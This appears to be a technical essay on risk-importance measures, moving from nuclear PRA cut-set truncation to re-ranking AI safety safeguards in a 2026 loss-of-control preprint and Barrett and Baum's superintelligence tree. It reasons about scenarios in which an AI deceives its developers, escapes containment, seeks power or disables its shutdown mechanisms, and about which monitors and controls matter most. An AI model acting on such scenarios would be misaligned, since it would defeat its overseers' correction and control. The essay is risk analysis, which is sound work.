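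Binary decision diagrams solve many of them. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) describes these diagrams as graphs that represent logical formulas. Each diagram is built by applying the Shannon expansion from the pump example to each event in turn, and any repeated part is drawn only once.

*A Modern Fairy Tale*, an essay on PRA calculations, uses a formula with three events, a, b and c, that shows both how the diagrams work and where cut sets go wrong. It can describe a switch that selects one of two pumps. Let a mean that the switch is set to pump 1, b that pump 1 fails and c that pump 2 fails. The water stops if a and b are both true, or if c is true and a is not. Each event has a probability of 0.1. The diagram has three nodes:

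1. Is the switch set to pump 1? If yes (0.1), go to node 2. If no (0.9), go to node 3.
2. Has pump 1 failed? If yes (0.1), the water stops.
3. Has pump 2 failed? If yes (0.1), the water stops.

The calculation runs from the bottom up. Nodes 2 and 3 each have a value of 0.1, so the top node's value is exactly 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1. The program visits each node only once, however many routes pass through it. Epstein showed the committee a 37,000-node diagram that represented a billion cut sets.

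Cut sets give a different answer because they list only failures and cannot include "the switch is not set to pump 1". The cut sets are {a, b} and {c}, and their probabilities add up to 0.11. If the switch is set to pump 1 nine times out of ten, the exact answer is still 0.1 but the sum rises to 0.19, because the sum counts failures of pump 2 even when pump 2 is not in use.

Reactor models contain many conditions of this kind. Analysts usually start from an event tree, which follows an accident from its first event and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Each route through the tree is a sequence, such as "outside power is lost, the generators work, the cooling pumps fail". A cut-set calculation tends to drop the condition that the generators work.

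### What the exact calculation found

Epstein and Rauzy used a model of a Japanese nuclear plant losing its outside power. The model had 181 sequences, 171 of which led to core damage, with up to 1,700 basic events in a sequence. They calculated each sequence exactly with a diagram and compared the result with RiskSpectrum's, which was calculated with a threshold that Epstein later recalled as about 10⁻¹¹ or 10⁻¹².

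The cut-set result was too low for 53 sequences and too high for the other 128. For nine sequences, it was less than half the true frequency. Epstein blamed truncation for the underestimates, and the rare-event approximation and poor handling of systems that work for the overestimates. The order of the sequences changed, as did the component rankings, though less, according to the article, which cautions against drawing definitive conclusions from one model.

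Epstein and his colleagues later examined other models. For the largest core damage sequence at an American plant, all 462 cut sets on the program's list came from the top four levels of a 133-level fault tree, and about 96% of the model's basic events appeared in none of them. The plain sum was nearly twice the exact value for that part of the tree, but for the service water system at the Seabrook plant it was too low by a factor of ten.

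In a comparison using one of the NRC's own plant models, many sequences had the wrong values and were ranked in the wrong order, yet the total core damage frequency was almost exactly right. Epstein called this fortuitous because errors in both directions had cancelled out. Even without such cancellation, a total can be right when the ranking beneath it is wrong.

### A component that disappears

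For example, suppose the water tank appears in 200 cut sets. Each one combines the tank's rupture with other failures that occur together at a frequency of 0.00005 per year, and has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻¹³ per year. The rest of the model has 10 cut sets at 8 × 10⁻⁷ per year each, 200 at 9 × 10⁻⁹, 300 at 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 400 at 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The table shows what an analyst would see when lowering the threshold.

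| Threshold per year | Cut sets kept | Core damage per million years | FV of the tank | RAW of the tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10 | 8.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 210 | 9.80 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 510 | 9.98 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 910 | 10.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹² | 910 | 10.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹³ | 1,110 | 10.00 | 0.00001 | 1,001 |

The total settles once the cut-off is lowered to 10⁻¹¹, and a careful analyst would run the model once more at 10⁻¹² and stop. The 10⁻¹² cut-off also satisfies the rule of seven powers of ten. At that cut-off the tank appears in none of the listed cut sets, so its FV is 0 and its RAW is 1, the same values as a component that has no effect on safety.

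In fact, if the tank ruptured, each of its 200 cut sets would have a frequency of 0.00005 instead of 5 × 10⁻¹³. Together they would lead to core damage about once in 100 years, a thousand times more often than now. The threshold was suitable for the total core damage frequency, which includes the tank's tiny failure probability, but RAW is calculated as if the tank had already failed. The error in FV is harmless, since 0.00001 is far below the 0.005 cut-off. The error in RAW could lead an operator to class the tank as low in safety significance, unless the check on backups or the expert panel caught it.

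According to Epstein and Rauzy's account to the committee, Nicolas Duflot found this kind of instability in a French reference model. At a threshold that was good enough for the core damage frequency, the values and order of the importance measures kept changing. Rauzy said that an event's RAW could be 1 until the threshold reached a certain level, and then 10,000.

The amount of RAW a threshold can hide depends on the component's failure probability, p. If D is the combined frequency of the discarded cut sets that contain the component, and PB is the total frequency, the calculated RAW is too low by about D / (p × PB). With a total of 10⁻⁵, the threshold could hide a RAW above 2 for a pump that fails one time in 1,000 only if the pump's discarded cut sets added up to more than 10⁻⁸. That would take over 10,000 cut sets just below a threshold of 10⁻¹². A single discarded cut set is enough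 to hide a RAW above 2 for the tank.

### Remedies and the defenders' reply

Weglian's tutorial recommends rerunning the whole model with the event's probability set to one, especially for unlikely events. Each of the tank's cut sets then has a value of 0.00005 when the program compares it with the threshold, so the program keeps them all. This needs an extra run for each event, but the formula above suggests that analysts can limit these runs to the most reliable components. They can also track RAW along with the total as they lower the threshold, although in the table both would have looked settled at 10⁻¹².

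Some developers proposed building an exact diagram from the cut sets that the program had kept. Epstein objected that this gives the exact value of an incomplete list. The exact value is also the lowest of the three usual estimates, so using it further lowers a total that truncation has already made too low. The plain sum errs upward, in the opposite direction to truncation.

An exact diagram of the whole model would solve the problem, but it may not fit in a computer's memory. Canavan estimated in 2007 that the diagram for a very large PRA would need about 40 terabytes. According to Epstein, Olivier Nusbaumer calculated the full model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland without truncation. *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Nusbaumer, 2007) describes the approach. However, the 2018 article on computational uncertainties warned that diagrams could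 become too large for models with several hundred basic events or more.

Canavan defended the usual methods. EPRI had tested models from four American plants, and in each the cut-set total was stable and, as intended, slightly too high. Sequences changed rank only when they contributed almost nothing to the total, and he guessed that Epstein's largest errors were in sequences close to the threshold. A committee member asked Epstein whether that was so, but he could not remember. Canavan blamed the serious errors on modellers who broke the rules, for example by entering an event that happens every day as a "probability" of 365.

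He also argued that RAW becomes stable once the total does, unless the component is very unlikely to fail. The formula supports him for ordinary pumps and valves, but the tank falls under his exception. EPRI had little evidence on this point, because it had done only a few RAW calculations and had not reached the planned study. Both men had an interest in the outcome. EPRI provided a competing program, and Epstein's employer sold PRA software, though Epstein was also the Asian agent for RiskSpectrum, the program his study had criticized.

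George Apostolakis, who chaired the meeting, thought the dispute mattered less than it seemed, because regulators ask only whether RAW is above 2, not whether it is 6 or 10. Epstein agreed, provided the values were really on the correct side of 2, but a RAW that rises from 1 to 1,001 crosses that threshold.

John Stetkar, a member of the committee, gave the most convincing explanation for the disagreement. In the comparisons he had seen, results for American plants tended to support Canavan, and results for European plants tended to support Epstein and Rauzy. He expected the problem to grow with new reactors, whose passive safety features have very small failure probabilities.

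### Scenarios that AI risk models leave out

AI risk models have far fewer events than a reactor model, but their builders also truncate. They choose a few representative scenarios by judgement and model only those. For example, the non-profit SaferAI selected nine combinations of attacker, target and method for its cyberattack models. This drops the other combinations before anyone calculates any risks. A PRA program applies a known threshold, but a team choosing by judgement may keep no record of what it left out or how unlikely it thought those combinations were.

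The three routes in the tree for Anthropic's safeguards were a wrongly vetted account (0.006), an ordinary account (0.003) and stolen weights (0.002). If a team had time for only the two most likely scenarios, it would keep 82% of the calculated risk, but weight security would appear in neither. Its RAW would fall from 91.6 to 1, and the team would miss the safeguard whose failure would raise the risk most.

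To check whether its risk total has converged, a team could start by listing every combination of attacker, target and method. For example, five kinds of attacker, four kinds of target and six methods give 120 combinations. Suppose the team modelled nine of them and estimated their combined expected damage at $90 million a year. It could then draw 12 of the other 111 at random and estimate them roughly. If those averaged $0.5 million a year, the scenarios left out would add about $55 million, so the nine would cover only 62% of the risk. The team could model the next most important scenarios and repeat the check until the share left out was small. However, a random sample can easily miss one very damaging scenario, and it cannot include a kind of attack that is not on the list.

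The ranking needs its own check, like Weglian's reruns. For each safeguard, the team would assume it had failed and choose the scenarios again. For example, if weight security had failed, theft would go from the least likely route to the most likely, and any team would include it. This takes only a few minutes of discussion per safeguard because the team can see that a new scenario belongs at the top without exact probabilities.

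The check matters most for safeguards that rarely fail. Suppose a team leaves out scenarios that account for 1% of the risk. If all of them involve a classifier that fails 5% of the time, the classifier's RAW will be too low by only about 0.2. If they all involve a theft with a probability of 0.002, the RAW of theft will be too low by about 5.

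## A 2026 model of losing control of AI, ranked again

The tree for Anthropic's safeguards used invented probabilities because nobody had published real ones. A full set of probabilities has been published for the loss of human control over AI, though they are weakly grounded. *Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), a preprint posted in June without peer review, estimates a 12.8% chance of this loss by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. It does not calculate FV, RAW or Birnbaum importance, but it includes every input, so anyone can calculate them.

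### Six threats and eleven safeguards

The 2026 model is a bowtie, a diagram with the top event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. The left half works as a fault tree. Each threat has a probability of arising by 2070 and two or three safeguards against it. Humans lose control if a threat arises and all of its safeguards fail.

A deceptively aligned AI behaves well until it can safely act on other goals. Value lock-in means an AI's goals can no longer be corrected, and corrigibility is an AI's willingness to accept correction. Compute controls limit the computing power and scale of AI models.

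| Threat | Probability | Safeguards and their failure probabilities | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 0.15 | sandboxing 0.6, compute controls 0.4, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.62% |
| Power seeking | 0.18 | red-team testing 0.5, international governance 0.55, compute controls 0.4 | 1.98% |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | corrigibility training 0.6, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.70% |
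| Value lock-in | 0.12 | value-update protocols 0.55, monitoring 0.5, alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.49% |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | hardware failsafe 0.65, redundant kill switches 0.6, compute controls 0.4 | 2.18% |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | access control 0.45, international governance 0.55 | 2.48% |

Each row is a minimal cut set. The misuse path has order three and the others have order four. No safeguard appears in every row, so the tree has no bottleneck. The six paths add up to 12.4%.

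The model has 17 safeguard entries but only 11 different safeguards, because four appear under more than one threat. NASA advises analysts to give a repeated event the same name everywhere, because software may count one failure as two if the names differ. The calculations below treat each repeated safeguard as one event. Otherwise, the importance of alignment techniques, for example, would be split among three rows.

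### Where the inputs come from

The inputs come from books, surveys, reports and online discussions, and none comes from a record of how often a safeguard has failed. The notes in the input table often list "no direct quote" for a range, which was inferred instead. The 0.6 for sandboxing, for instance, is based partly on informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another, playing its guard, to let it out.

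Some of the model's inputs are estimates of the catastrophe itself. For the probability that alignment techniques fail, the authors cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and a survey of AI researchers about the same kind of outcome. They report that their 12.8% result agrees with expert estimates, including Ord's and the survey's. This agreement is weak evidence for the model because Ord and the survey were also sources for its inputs.

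The line between threats and safeguards is also unclear. The subverted-shutdown threat describes kill switches that an AI has already disabled, yet the model includes redundant kill switches among the safeguards against it. If the 0.14 already accounts for the backups failing, the model counts their benefit twice.

Better inputs would be hard to find. Jackson and colleagues note that loss of control has no historical analogues, which makes it difficult even to list the scenarios. A single failure probability also has to cover 44 years in which AI systems will change greatly. The researchers say that sandboxing becomes less effective as AI becomes more capable, but the model has only one number for it.

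### Why the interval is so narrow

Each input in the model has a low, a most likely and a high value. For alignment techniques these are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. A Monte Carlo simulation drew a random value for every input from its range, calculated the total and repeated this 1,000 times. The median total was 12.8%.

The table above gives 12.4% because it uses only the most likely values. Four of the six threats have ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it. Deceptive alignment, for example, has a most likely value of 0.20 and a range of 0.15 to 0.30, so its average is about 0.217. Using the averages instead gives 12.9%, close to the published figure.

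An interval of 11.3% to 14.4% is surprisingly narrow, given how uncertain the inputs are. This is mostly because each input is drawn independently, though the paper presents it as a sign of consistency. In a typical run, some values are too high and others too low, and the errors largely cancel out. But if experts are generally too optimistic about AI safety, most of the inputs will be wrong in the same direction. Setting every input to its low value gives a total of 4.3%, and setting them all high gives 30.1%. These are extremes, but a shared bias among experts could push the answer well outside the published interval.

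The model also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the safeguards on each path instead overlapped completely, so that the others failed whenever the most reliable one did, self-improvement would have a path probability of 0.15 × 0.4 = 6%, and the six paths would add up to 37.7%, three times the original total. The true total is presumably between these two figures. Jackson and colleagues say that most AI risk models assume independence, an assumption that can rarely be justified. They add that the number of possible correlations grows much faster than the number of inputs. Five inputs form ten pairs, while the 23 entries in the preprint's threat table form 253.

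The right half of the bowtie has a more basic problem. For each of six consequences, such as infrastructure collapse or human extinction, the paper multiplies the probability of losing control by the failure probabilities of further safeguards and by a severity score of up to 10. The sum of these products is an expected severity of 1.85. The paper describes this as the average outcome if humans lose control, even though the figure already includes the probability of losing control, and concludes that safeguards would keep the damage low to moderate.

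But the 1.85 seems to already include the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the six products add up to 14.1, and 14.1 × 0.128 is 1.8. The expected severity after a loss of control would then be 14.1, which is above the top of the scale because several consequences can happen at once. The low score therefore mostly reflects the 87% chance that humans keep control.

### Ranking the safeguards

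The table below uses the most likely values and keeps the paper's assumption that no two threats occur together. The six cut sets therefore cannot overlap, so the sum of their probabilities is exact.

| Safeguard | Failure probability | FV | Birnbaum | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment techniques | 0.45 | 46.6% | 0.129 | 1.57 |
| Compute controls | 0.40 | 46.5% | 0.145 | 1.70 |
| International governance | 0.55 | 35.8% | 0.081 | 1.29 |
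| Monitoring | 0.50 | 33.6% | 0.084 | 1.34 |
| Corrigibility training | 0.60 | 21.7% | 0.045 | 1.14 |
| Access control | 0.45 | 19.9% | 0.055 | 1.24 |
| Redundant kill switches | 0.60 | 17.6% | 0.036 | 1.12 |
| Hardware failsafe | 0.65 | 17.6% | 0.034 | 1.09 |
| Red-team testing | 0.50 | 15.9% | 0.040 | 1.16 |
| Sandboxing | 0.60 | 13.0% | 0.027 | 1.09 |
| Value-update protocols | 0.55 | 11.9% | 0.027 | 1.10 |

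For example, compute controls appear on the paths for self-improvement, power seeking and subverted shutdown. These paths add up to 5.78 of the 12.44 percentage points, which gives an FV of 46.5%. Dividing 0.0578 by the controls' failure probability of 0.4 gives a Birnbaum importance of 0.145.

The four safeguards that appear on several paths rank highest on every measure, but their order depends on the measure. Alignment techniques rank above compute controls on FV but below them on Birnbaum importance and RAW. Governance and monitoring also swap places. As with the two pumps in the first section, this happens because Birnbaum importance ignores a safeguard's own failure probability.

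The top two safeguards, alignment techniques and compute controls, are practically tied on FV. If compute controls failed 40.2% of the time instead of 40%, they would match alignment techniques, and no expert could defend choosing one of those figures over the other.

The order of governance and monitoring by FV depends on which of two inconsistent ranges is used for governance. The range is 0.45 to 0.65 in the table but 40% to 60% in the notes beside it. Using the midpoint of the second range, 0.5, would lower the FV of governance to 33.6% and raise that of monitoring to 34.8%. Birnbaum importance and RAW already rank monitoring higher.

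Jackson and colleagues suggest testing models that nobody can check against events by seeing whether the importance ranking stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. Passing this test cannot show that a model is right, but a ranking that changes easily is a warning. By this standard, the lead of the top four looks firmer than their order.

According to NASA, the importances in a fault tree usually fall into clusters that are orders of magnitude apart, so the ranking does not depend much on precise data. Often fewer than a fifth of the events account for more than 90% of the probability. In this model, the most important safeguard has only four times the FV of the least important, so small errors in the data can change the ranking.

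### A safeguard missing from the published chart

The paper's own sensitivity analysis moved groups of inputs to the ends of their ranges, with 10,000 simulated runs for each change. Changing all six threat probabilities had the largest effect, moving the total from 8.2% at the low end to 17.9% at the high end. Alignment techniques came second, changing the total by about 10.5% of its value in either direction. Governance and the shutdown mechanisms changed it by 5% to 6%, and access control by about 4%.

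The failure probability of every safeguard on the left side of the bowtie has a range of plus or minus 0.1, so moving one to either end of its range changes the total by 0.1 times its Birnbaum importance. The chart should therefore rank single safeguards by Birnbaum importance, but it leaves out compute controls, which rank first. Raising their failure probability from 0.4 to 0.5 increases the total from 12.4% to 13.9%, a change of 11.6%. With the same most likely values, alignment techniques produce a change of 10.4%.

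The chart also omits monitoring, which would move the total by 6.7%, slightly more than governance. A policymaker who relied on the chart would see alignment techniques as the leading safeguard and would not learn that limits on computing power matter at least as much in the paper's model.

The threats rank highest partly because the analysis varies six of them at once. No threat alone changes the total by more than 10.8%, which is less than the change from compute controls. If all 11 safeguards varied together, the total would range from 6.6% to 20.8%, a wider range than the threats produce. A group's rank in such a chart depends on how many inputs the analyst puts in it.

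### Why the reactor cut-offs do not transfer

All 11 safeguards exceed the reactor cut-off of 0.005 for FV. Value-update protocols have the lowest FV, 0.119, which is about 24 times the cut-off. But none of the safeguards reaches the RAW cut-off of 2, and the highest RAW is 1.70.

The RAW result has little to do with how much the safeguards matter. A basic event with probability p cannot have a RAW above 1/p, because the current risk already includes the cases in which the event happens. Eight of the 11 safeguards fail at least half of the time, so their RAW could not exceed 2 even if they were on every path. The other three could exceed 2 in theory, but compute controls would need an FV above 67%, and alignment techniques and access control would each need one above 82%.

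No safeguard in this model is as reliable as the parts that the RAW cut-off is meant to identify, such as the reactor's water tank. The cut-off would become useful if a safeguard became much more reliable. If alignment techniques failed only 5% of the time, the total would fall to 7.3% and the techniques' FV would be only 9%, but their RAW would rise to 2.7, so operators would have to protect them as they protect a reliable valve.

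The FV cut-off, by contrast, fails because the model has so few safeguards. A reactor model spreads its risk over thousands of components, so a share of 0.5% is large. In a model with 11 safeguards, each on at least one of six similar paths, every safeguard has a large share. Adding detail to the tree would reduce the shares without making anything safer.

The total risk is also much higher than in the reactor examples. In this model, an FV of 0.005 corresponds to 0.06 percentage points of risk by 2070, or about 1 in 70,000 per year if spread evenly. That is more than the entire core damage frequency in those examples, 1 in 100,000 per year, and the harm is far worse. A safeguard below the cut-off could therefore still be worth considerable effort.

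Holtec, which is developing a small reactor called the SMR-300, proposes adjusting the FV and RAW limits to the plant's estimated risk, partly because that risk is much lower than at older plants. According to an NRC staff evaluation, the company says its method applies only to this design and requires a technically adequate PRA. For loss of control, the same reasoning would support a lower FV cut-off, but every safeguard already exceeds the current one. A cut-off that separates the safeguards would have to come from the AI model itself. The largest gap is between monitoring, at 34%, and corrigibility training, at 22%, but a line drawn there would be at least as arbitrary as the reactor limits.

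### When threats arise together

All of these rankings assume that no two threats occur together. The model's inputs cast doubt on this. The most likely values of the threat probabilities add up to 0.89, which under this assumption leaves only an 11% chance that no threat arises by 2070. The high ends of the ranges add up to 1.28. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot add up to more than 1, so the 17.9% in the sensitivity analysis describes an impossible case. The same problem would affect roughly a tenth of the simulated runs.

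The assumption is also implausible because a dangerous system would probably pose several threats at once. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. According to the article, AI would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system with all of these abilities could seek power, deceive its developers and disable its off switch.

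Without the assumption, the paths can overlap, and the three ways of calculating the top event's probability give different answers. The table below shows the results for threats that arise independently, at two sets of probabilities, and for the case where all six threats are present.

| Threats | Plain sum | Min-cut upper bound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, most likely values | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.4% |
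| Independent, highest values | 18.0% | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| All six present | 88.0% | 61.8% | 53.6% |

The exact values come from Shannon expansion on the four repeated safeguards, which gives 16 cases. Within a case the six paths are independent, so their probabilities are easy to combine. For example, if the compute controls, alignment techniques, monitoring and governance all work, no path can open, because every path requires at least one of them to fail.

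The min-cut upper bound is too high because it treats the paths as independent. Alignment techniques that fail on the self-improvement path also fail on the deceptive-alignment and lock-in paths, so the paths tend to open together, which leaves more cases in which none is open.

NASA considers the plain sum accurate when the basic events have probabilities below 0.1, and advises a better method when the sum of the cut sets exceeds 0.1. Every input in the preprint is 0.1 or higher, and the sum is 12.4%, so the preprint is outside both limits. At the most likely values, the sum is only about 9% higher than the exact 11.4%, but with all six threats present it is 64% too high. If compute controls were certain to fail, the sum would put the probability of losing control at an impossible 144%, while the exact figure is 76%.

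The overlap barely affects the ranking when the threats are independent. Compute controls and alignment techniques remain tied, with exact FVs of 44.2% and 44.1%, followed by governance at 34.4% and monitoring at 31.7%. The order changes when all six threats are present. The next table compares the FV calculated from the plain sum with the exact share of risk that a perfect safeguard would remove.

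| Safeguard | FV from the plain sum | Exact FV |
|---|---|---|
| Compute controls | 42.5% | 27.9% |
| Alignment techniques | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| International governance | 40.6% | 34.5% |
| Monitoring | 29.4% | 17.6% |
| Access control | 28.1% | 26.3% |

Governance moves from third place to first, and access control from fifth to third. Both protect against misuse, which is the easiest path to open because it has only two safeguards. Perfect access control would prevent a loss of control only when misuse was the only open path, which happens 14% of the time. The subverted-shutdown path is the only open one 6% of the time, and each of the others less often. Perfect alignment techniques close three paths, but another is often open anyway. The plain sum counts all three in full.

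RAW is even less useful here. The risk is already 53.6%, so no failure can raise it by more than a factor of 1.87 (1/0.536), which is below the reactor cut-off of 2.

With the same inputs, even the importance of misuse depends on whether threats can coincide. If they exclude one another, making misuse certain would rule out the other five threats and put the risk at 24.75%, which gives a RAW of 1.99, just below the reactor cut-off. If they are independent, making misuse certain would raise the risk from 11.4% to 31.3%, which gives a RAW of 2.74, well above the cut-off.

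The plain sum can be inaccurate even when the total is low. Suppose there is a 15% chance (an invented figure) that someone builds a system that poses all six threats, and that otherwise none of them arises. The plain sum gives 0.15 × 0.88 = 13.2%, which is close to the published estimate and would not look suspicious. The exact answer is 0.15 × 0.536 = 8.0%. The ranking in this case is the one with governance first, because the ranking depends on what happens when all six threats are present, however unlikely that is.

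## The same catastrophe drawn as a different tree

An analyst who ranks safeguards with the June 2026 preprint also accepts the shape of its tree, which starts from six threats, any of which can lead to loss of control. The tree in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes a similar disaster but starts from six conditions that must all hold. This difference alone moves some safeguards from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

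### Six conditions that must all hold

Their top event is a major global catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. People build a "seed AI" that can improve its own software or hardware. It takes off through a series of ever more intelligent versions, gains enough power to dominate the world, and uses that power to cause a catastrophe. For this to happen, all of the following must be true:

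1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Someone creates a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains power over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six, so each is a bottleneck with an FV of 1.

The alternatives appear lower in the tree, where Barrett and Baum list seven kinds of seed AI. These include an emulation of a whole human brain, an AI that specializes in AI research and one that emerges from a network such as the internet. Brain emulation takes three steps (scanning a brain, digitizing the scan and simulating it), so its cut sets have two more events than those of the other kinds.

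Containment has two parts. Takeoff limits are meant to stop an AI from becoming superintelligent, and can fail in six ways: a fast or slow takeoff driven by more hardware, better hardware or better software. Superintelligence containment restricts an AI that is already superintelligent, and fails if the developers don't use any or if the AI escapes.

Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if either part fails, but they explain that the AI must both take off and escape containment, which calls for an AND gate. The AND gate makes more sense, since an AI stopped at either stage would not gain power. It gives 6 × 2 = 12 ways for containment to fail and 7 × 12 = 84 minimal cut sets, if the other four conditions count as one event each. Most of these cut sets have order seven. An OR gate would give 56, mostly of order six.

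The gate also affects the ranking. Suppose takeoff limits fail 50% of the time and superintelligence containment fails 60% (invented figures). With an AND gate, containment has an FV of 1. With an OR gate, its FV is 0.375, because failed takeoff limits would still cause the catastrophe even if containment were perfect.

### Gates that nobody can settle

Barrett and Baum were even less sure how to draw the human attempts to make an AI's goals safe, so they drew them in two different ways. One version has three approaches: mathematical proof before launch, training the AI during takeoff, and anything else. Each approach can fail in ten ways, because each of five kinds of failure (such as a flawed theory or sabotage) can happen before or during takeoff. If all three approaches have to fail, there are 1,000 combinations of failures, and the 84 cut sets become 84,000.

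The other version lists specific measures for making the AI's goals safe. Developers can build four kinds into the seed AI before launch, such as goal stability, which keeps the AI's goals the same as it improves itself. They can also take measures during takeoff. An upper gate joins the two stages, and a lower gate joins the four kinds of measures in the first stage. Barrett and Baum labelled both gates "AND/OR?" because either could be right. If one good measure is enough to make the goals safe, they become unsafe only when every measure fails, so the gate is AND. If every measure is necessary, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, so the gate is OR.

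The table below shows the four possibilities if each of the five measures independently fails half the time (an invented figure).

| Upper gate | Lower gate | Chance that goals are unsafe | FV of measures during takeoff | FV of goal stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| AND | OR | 47% | 100% | 7% |
| OR | AND | 53% | 88% | 6% |
| OR | OR | 97% | 3% | 3% |

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability. With equal weights, the chance that goals are unsafe is 50%, and the FV is 50% for measures during takeoff and 6% for goal stability. However, these are averages, and measures during takeoff matter greatly in three of the four trees and hardly at all in the other.

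### Where people can intervene

In the preprint, each safeguard is an event in the tree. Barrett and Baum instead draw interventions as decisions that change the probabilities of events. Research review boards could stop dangerous seed AI projects and require containment. Funding safety research would support human attempts to make the AI's goals safe. Enhancing human abilities would help mainly in a slow takeoff, when people might keep up with the AI. Confinement (restrictions built into the AI) and enforcement by other AIs would make escape harder.

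Review boards act on two of the six conditions, so an analyst would have to lower both probabilities together to see the boards' full effect. The importance of either condition alone would understate it.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Barrett and Baum worked, noted that estimating the probabilities would make it possible to judge each intervention. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) made a rough first attempt at these estimates in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They treated conditions 1, 2 and 6 as certain and estimated the other three from the published arguments of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom expects an AI with bad goals to hide them until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel expects it to reveal them before then. The blended column weights the two positions by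 how plausible Baum and colleagues found each.

| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| Catastrophe | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Baum and colleagues offer these numbers only as illustrations and think 0.25 is probably too high. All three conditions are bottlenecks, so FV cannot rank them. RAW is highest for containment on Bostrom's numbers (1.7) and for human attempts at safe goals on Goertzel's (2.5).

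Baum and colleagues also point out that cutting an AI off from people may make it easier to contain but harder to teach human values. On Goertzel's numbers, lowering the chance that containment fails from 0.5 to 0.4 does not reduce the risk if the chance of unsafe goals rises from 0.4 to 0.5. On Bostrom's, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the risk even if human attempts at safe goals become certain to fail (0.5 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.475, compared with 0.513). These results fit their positions, since Bostrom favours strict isolation and Goertzel an open project. An importance measure that changes one event at a time would not capture this trade-off.

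### The two trees side by side

The top events differ slightly. The preprint treats loss of control as the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of analysis that a superintelligence in charge of the world is not a catastrophe in itself, so safe goals can still prevent a catastrophe after humans have lost control.

| Event or safeguard | Barrett and Baum | June 2026 preprint |
|---|---|---|
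| Self-improvement | needed on every path | one threat of six, 13.0% of the risk |
| Containment | on every path, FV 100% | sandboxing, on one path, FV 13.0% |
| Safe goals | on every path, FV 100% | alignment techniques, on three paths, FV 46.6% |
| Deterrence, or the AI correcting its own goals | on every path, FV 100% | absent |
| Misuse of an aligned AI | absent | one threat of six, 19.9% of the risk |
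| Kill switches | absent | on one path, FV 17.6% |

In Barrett and Baum's tree, containment and safe goals back each other up on every path, whereas in the preprint's tree, sandboxing and alignment techniques do so only on the self-improvement path. Halving the failure probability of containment would therefore halve the risk in Barrett and Baum's tree, but halving that of sandboxing would cut the risk in the preprint's tree by only 6.5%. Halving the failure probability of safe goals would cut the risk by 50%, and halving that of alignment techniques would cut it by 23%.

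Part of the gap comes from how the safeguards are defined. Containment covers far more than sandboxing, and its takeoff limits resemble the preprint's compute controls. If an analyst merged sandboxing and compute controls into one safeguard called "containment", its FV in the preprint would be 46.5%, almost the same as the 46.6% for alignment techniques. The merged FV is no higher than that of compute controls alone, because compute controls already cover the only path that has sandboxing.

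Even after this merger, the two trees differ in how much either safeguard can achieve. Barrett and Baum consider only AIs that improve themselves, so their whole tree resembles one row of the preprint's. If an analyst put it there, all six bottlenecks would have an FV of about 13%.

### Splitting and merging events

The earlier ranking treated the preprint's compute controls as one event, with an FV of 46.5%. If the tree instead has a separate compute-control event for each threat, the FVs are 13.0% (self-improvement), 15.9% (power seeking) and 17.6% (subverted shutdown). All three then rank below corrigibility training (21.7%) and access control (19.9%), though the safeguards and the 12.4% total are the same.

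The right drawing depends on how the controls would fail. If one international agreement limits computing power and its collapse would remove the limits everywhere, the controls' failure is one event. If separate rules apply to training runs, to the purchase of computing power and to systems already running, three events may be more accurate. With all six threats present, drawing every repeated safeguard as separate, independent events would also raise the exact total risk from 53.6% to 61.8%.

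An analyst can also split an event into steps that must all happen or into alternatives, any one of which is enough to cause it, and these two kinds of split affect the importance measures differently.

| How the analyst splits an event | FV of each part | Birnbaum importance of each part | RAW of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies on different paths | a share of the original | a share of the original | lower; the excess over 1 is shared out |
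| Steps that must all happen | unchanged | lower | lower |
| Alternatives, each of which is enough | a share of the original | almost unchanged | unchanged |

The shares add up to the original figure if no cut set contains two of the parts and the cut sets rarely occur together. RRW changes with FV.

When the theft of Anthropic's model weights is split, as before, into reaching the weights (0.04) and getting them out (0.05), each step keeps the theft's FV of 0.18. But the RAW drops from 91.6 to 5.4 for reaching the weights and 4.4 for getting them out. Both steps now rank below the classifiers, whose RAW is 6.1, although the probability of a successful theft is unchanged.

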